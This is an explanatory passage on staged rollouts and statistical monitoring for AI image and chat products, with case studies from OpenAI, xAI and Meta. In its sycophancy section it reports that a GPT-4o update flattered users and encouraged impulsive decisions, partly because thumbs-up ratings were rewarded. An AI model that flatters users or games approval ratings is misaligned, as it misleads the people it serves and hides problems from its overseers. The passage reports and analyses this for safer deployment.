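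The vendor also needs a rule for moving to the next stage. Zhao and colleagues compare fixed schedules with two adaptive ones. One expands until it has enough data to detect the smallest change that matters, and the other expands as fast as a chosen limit on expected harm allows. In tests on real Uber data with an artificial 5% change in one measure, the harm-based schedule detected the change after 44 hours on average, and the others took 52 to 58 hours. The harm-based schedule exceeded its limit on harm in 12% of the tests, the same share as the slower fixed schedule.

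The restoration vendor could use the rule of three to limit harm. Suppose it accepts about 30 bad restorations per stage. After 100 clean uploads, the failure rate is probably below 3%, so the next stage can have 1,000 uploads. If those are clean too, the rate is probably below about 0.27%, and the next stage can have 11,000. Stages can grow roughly tenfold each time, but only if the vendor would have noticed a bad restoration.

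### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

When two versions are identical, a significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 1 time in 20 if the vendor runs it once. During a rollout, engineers want to check every hour or even after every upload. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and random differences between the groups will often cross the threshold at some point.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian measured this effect at Netflix in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). They ran 100 simulations in which the two groups did not differ and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 from each group. Two standard tests falsely detected a difference in 64 and 57 of the simulations. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated testing, detected no difference in any of them.

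A simple sequential test shows how this is possible. Suppose the restoration vendor wants to know whether the failure rate is still 1 in 100,000 or has risen to 1 in 1,000. It keeps a running ratio of how well the two rates explain the results. The ratio starts at 1, and then

each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.00001 = 100

each good result multiplies it by 0.999/0.99999, or about 0.999.

The vendor stops the rollout if the ratio reaches 20. If the failure rate is really 1 in 100,000, the ratio's average stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the vendor checks. A single failure within about the first 1,600 uploads stops the rollout. If the first failure comes later, the rollout continues, but a second failure by about the 6,300th upload stops it. Uber's system uses a related test that averages over many possible sizes of change instead of assuming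 one.

However, a sequential test requires stronger evidence at each look at the data. With Lindon and colleagues' formulas, the margin of error after 1,000 observations is about twice as wide as for a single planned look, so reaching the same precision takes about four times as many observations.

In return, engineers can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In one Netflix release, the test detected after about 65 seconds that videos were taking longer to start. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on several kinds of device. The company's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

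These calculations assume independent observations, but one customer may upload a whole album of related photos. Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring this dependence produced too many false alarms, even with a sequential test. They corrected for it by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn.

A sequential test limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed failures. If it raises no alert, the new version may be fine, or the sample may still be too small to reveal a failure.

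### How long a rare failure stays hidden

Playback problems at Netflix affected enough people to show up within seconds. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uploads usually takes much longer to appear. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 uploads for a 95% chance that it appears even once, which means 30 days at 10,000 uploads a day with every customer on the new version. In the five-day plan, the new version receives only 7,600 uploads before it reaches everyone, and the chance that the failure appears among them is about 7%.

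*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed language-model product 5% to 10% of traffic at first and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. For the restoration tool, that would cover 500 to 2,000 uploads, which would have a 0.5% to 2% chance of including the rare failure. The advice is reasonable for common problems, but two days without a failure would provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

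These times are correct only if the vendor detects every failure. If users report only 1 failure in 100 and nothing else detects them, the wait is 100 times as long. The vendor then needs 30 million uploads for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, which takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years. By then, the tool would have produced about 300 bad pictures.

Poor reporting can hide more common failures too. At the rate of 0.15%, the first four days of the plan would produce 11 or 12 failures, nearly all on old scans, while the vendor's test of 1,000 photos would usually produce none. But there would be only about an 11% chance that anyone reported one of the rollout's failures before the new version reached everyone.

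An automated check helps far more than a slower rollout. If the check caught 80% of failures, the wait for the 1-in-100,000 failure would fall from 3,000 days to about 38. If it also wrongly flagged 1 good picture in 1,000, staff would have to review about 10 false alarms a day.

Showing that a new version is worse takes even more data than seeing one failure. Suppose the old version fails on 1 upload in 100,000 and the new one fails on 2 in 100,000. The vendor would need about 2.4 million uploads in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a single test at the 5% level. At 5,000 uploads a day per group, collecting them would take more than 15 months. By contrast, in simulations by Zhao and colleagues, about 12,000 observations were enough on average to detect a 5% change in an event that occurred in 70% of sessions.

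Large products have an advantage in staged rollouts because even a small rollout receives many uploads. With 10 million uploads a day, a 1% rollout receives 300,000 in three days, but that volume helps only if someone detects the failures.

### Whether early uploads represent later ones

A staged rollout takes its inputs from customers, so it may seem to remove the problem in premise 2, that test inputs differ from deployment inputs. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues that a change can do well on a curated test but badly on unusual real documents, and that only a live experiment will catch this before the change becomes standard. That claim is too strong, since replaying a good sample of real documents could also catch the failure. But a live experiment also uses the real software and settings, which removes the mismatch between test environment and product that caused the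 largest errors in OpenAI's replays.

Starting small also limits the damage. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That estimate covers software faults of every kind.

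The first users in a staged rollout may not resemble the later ones. People who volunteer for an alpha tend to be enthusiasts, who may own better phones and be more patient with odd results. Even a randomized experiment can have this problem if it covers too few places. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities may cause trouble when it reaches every city.

Random assignment across all users deals with much of this objection, because it makes the early group representative of the vendor's current customers, apart from chance differences. But the group can't include people who will sign up because of the new feature, and they may upload a new kind of picture.

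Chance matters most for small groups. If 1% of uploads show women wearing hijabs, the 100 uploads on day 1 may well include none, but by the end of day 3 the new version will have received about 26 such photos. Even if the new version replaces the hijab every time, the vendor could easily miss these failures in an average across all uploads. An automated check for unrequested changes to clothing would find them without recording which customers wear a hijab.

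A vendor can also expand by type of photo, accepting clear portraits first and scans only after testing them separately. By the rule of three, it needs 600 scans processed without a failure to show that their failure rate is below 0.5%. If scans make up 30% of uploads, a rollout to 5% of users would supply 600 in four days. The same rollout would take more than three years to supply 600 photos of a kind that makes up 0.1% of uploads, so the vendor would do better to ask customers for examples.

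The mix of uploads can change again after the rollout ends, so monitoring has to continue once the system reaches all users. Nobody could have predicted from earlier uploads that asking chatbots to "restore" photos that did not exist would suddenly become popular. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for changes in how people use a system and repeating difficult tests when conditions change.

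A staged release also delays improvements, which is a drawback when inputs are changing quickly. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues compared rules for updating prediction models on 13 data streams. When retraining required few resources, removing the canary stage, and with it the ability to roll back, gave a better overall result on 11 of the 13. But their measure counted every wrong prediction equally, and a vendor that wants to avoid a few very harmful outputs has more reason to accept a delay.

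### Private uploads and the people in them

The privacy limits on replay also apply to rollouts, even when a customer's complaint suggests that something went wrong. Developers can save the result from an output classifier, like the one that checks GPT-4o's voice, and discard the picture, but the classifier covers only failures that someone has anticipated. Monitoring can itself leak private data, so *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends removing personal information from logs and restricting access to them.

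Making failures easier to report is a less expensive way to find rare ones sooner. If a button below each picture raised the share of failures that customers report from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the wait for a report of the 1-in-100,000 failure would fall from 3,000 days to 300. Customers could also choose to attach the photo, giving the vendor a clear example it has permission to examine.

Unlike a test, a staged rollout finds failures by letting them happen to people. Customers in an alpha can agree to the risk in advance, but the people in their photos usually can't and may never learn that an altered picture exists. These people need a way to report a picture without an account. Releasing a feature to a small percentage of users doesn't limit the number of people exposed this way very well, because one user can upload photos of many people.

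### Face uploads in DALL·E 2

OpenAI released DALL·E 2, an image generator that could also edit uploaded pictures, in stages during 2022. According to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI started with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in the spring, then added 1,000 users a week, then opened a paid beta to more than a million people. In September, it opened DALL·E 2 to everyone. By then, over 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day.

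In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) reports that users had made over 3 million images by May. OpenAI monitored the images for forbidden content. Of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% were flagged, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags. That is fewer than about 1 confirmed violation per 6,700 downloaded or shared images. This figure excludes unflagged violations and poor edits.

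OpenAI held back uploads containing realistic faces for longer than other DALL·E inputs. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) explains that the tool rejected them to reduce the risk of deceptive images. On September 19, 2022, the company emailed users that it would accept them again, according to Gizmodo (2022). OpenAI had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse, and users had asked to edit family photos. One reconstructive surgeon was already using the tool to help patients picture their results.

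This was a stratified expansion that allowed the riskiest uploads last. As with any such plan, images made while the tool rejected faces were little help in predicting what would happen once it accepted them. The announcements give no failure rate for edited faces, so they don't show how well the plan worked.

### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI expanded its group of testers for GPT-4o's voice mode before releasing it to customers. According to the system card, more than 100 outside testers, who spoke a total of 45 languages, tried the model from March to June 2024. Ten people took part in the first phase, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. They used the iPhone app, as customers would, only in the final phase.

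OpenAI planned to start an alpha with a small group of paying subscribers in late June, but postponed it by a month. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, it gave several reasons, including work on the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". When the alpha began, VentureBeat reported that it was unclear how OpenAI was choosing the users. They all paid $20 a month, so they were not a random sample of the people who would eventually talk to ChatGPT.

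During the alpha, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing, as part of its precautions against copying music. While access was still limited, it also found that the model imitated users' voices in rare cases, and it added a safeguard against this.

### The sycophancy reversal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened even though the company had tested the update on real users.

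OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to release the model because of the positive results from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

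OpenAI's A/B test missed the sycophancy because of how it graded answers. People often approve of an answer that flatters them, so measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences could make a sycophantic model look better. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believes contributed to the problem. Unrealistic inputs and rarity don't explain the miss, since the test involved real users with real questions and the behavior was common enough for OpenAI to recognize it within days. A longer test with the same measures would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

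OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about behavior even when A/B results are good. It also planned an alpha phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Their comments could reveal problems that don't show up in ratings, although volunteers may differ from other users.

### Grok's image editing and Meta's Instagram feature

Some releases cause trouble because of what the company decided to allow. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualized images of real women and children without their consent. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that researchers found thousands of such images an hour. Testers would probably have needed only a few requests, not 300,000 uploads, to find a harm that frequent.

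xAI added restrictions in two steps. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did little for someone whose picture a subscriber chose. On January 14, it announced a block on editing images of real people into revealing clothing, which applied to all users on the social network X, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. According to the broadcaster DW, X also stopped users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

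A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block was not yet working. A vendor therefore has to test a reversal as carefully as a release. X also said it would remove posts showing nudity without the subject's consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Removal helps, but it can't delete copies people have already saved.

Meta's case was more clearly a product choice. Its image generator, Muse Image, launched on July 7, 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). Users could mention a public Instagram account to generate images from its photos (Miller, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*, 2026). Meta had made all public accounts available by default, and owners who objected had to change their settings.

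Many users complained, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, three days after launch, saying it had "missed the mark" (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). The objections were about permission, not faulty pictures, so a test that measured only how often the tool produced a bad image could not have predicted them.

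A percentage rollout would have given little protection here. Even if Meta had offered the feature to only 1% of its users, those users could have used photos from every public account. Limiting the feature at first to photos from accounts whose owners had agreed to take part would have protected everyone else and shown Meta how many people were willing.
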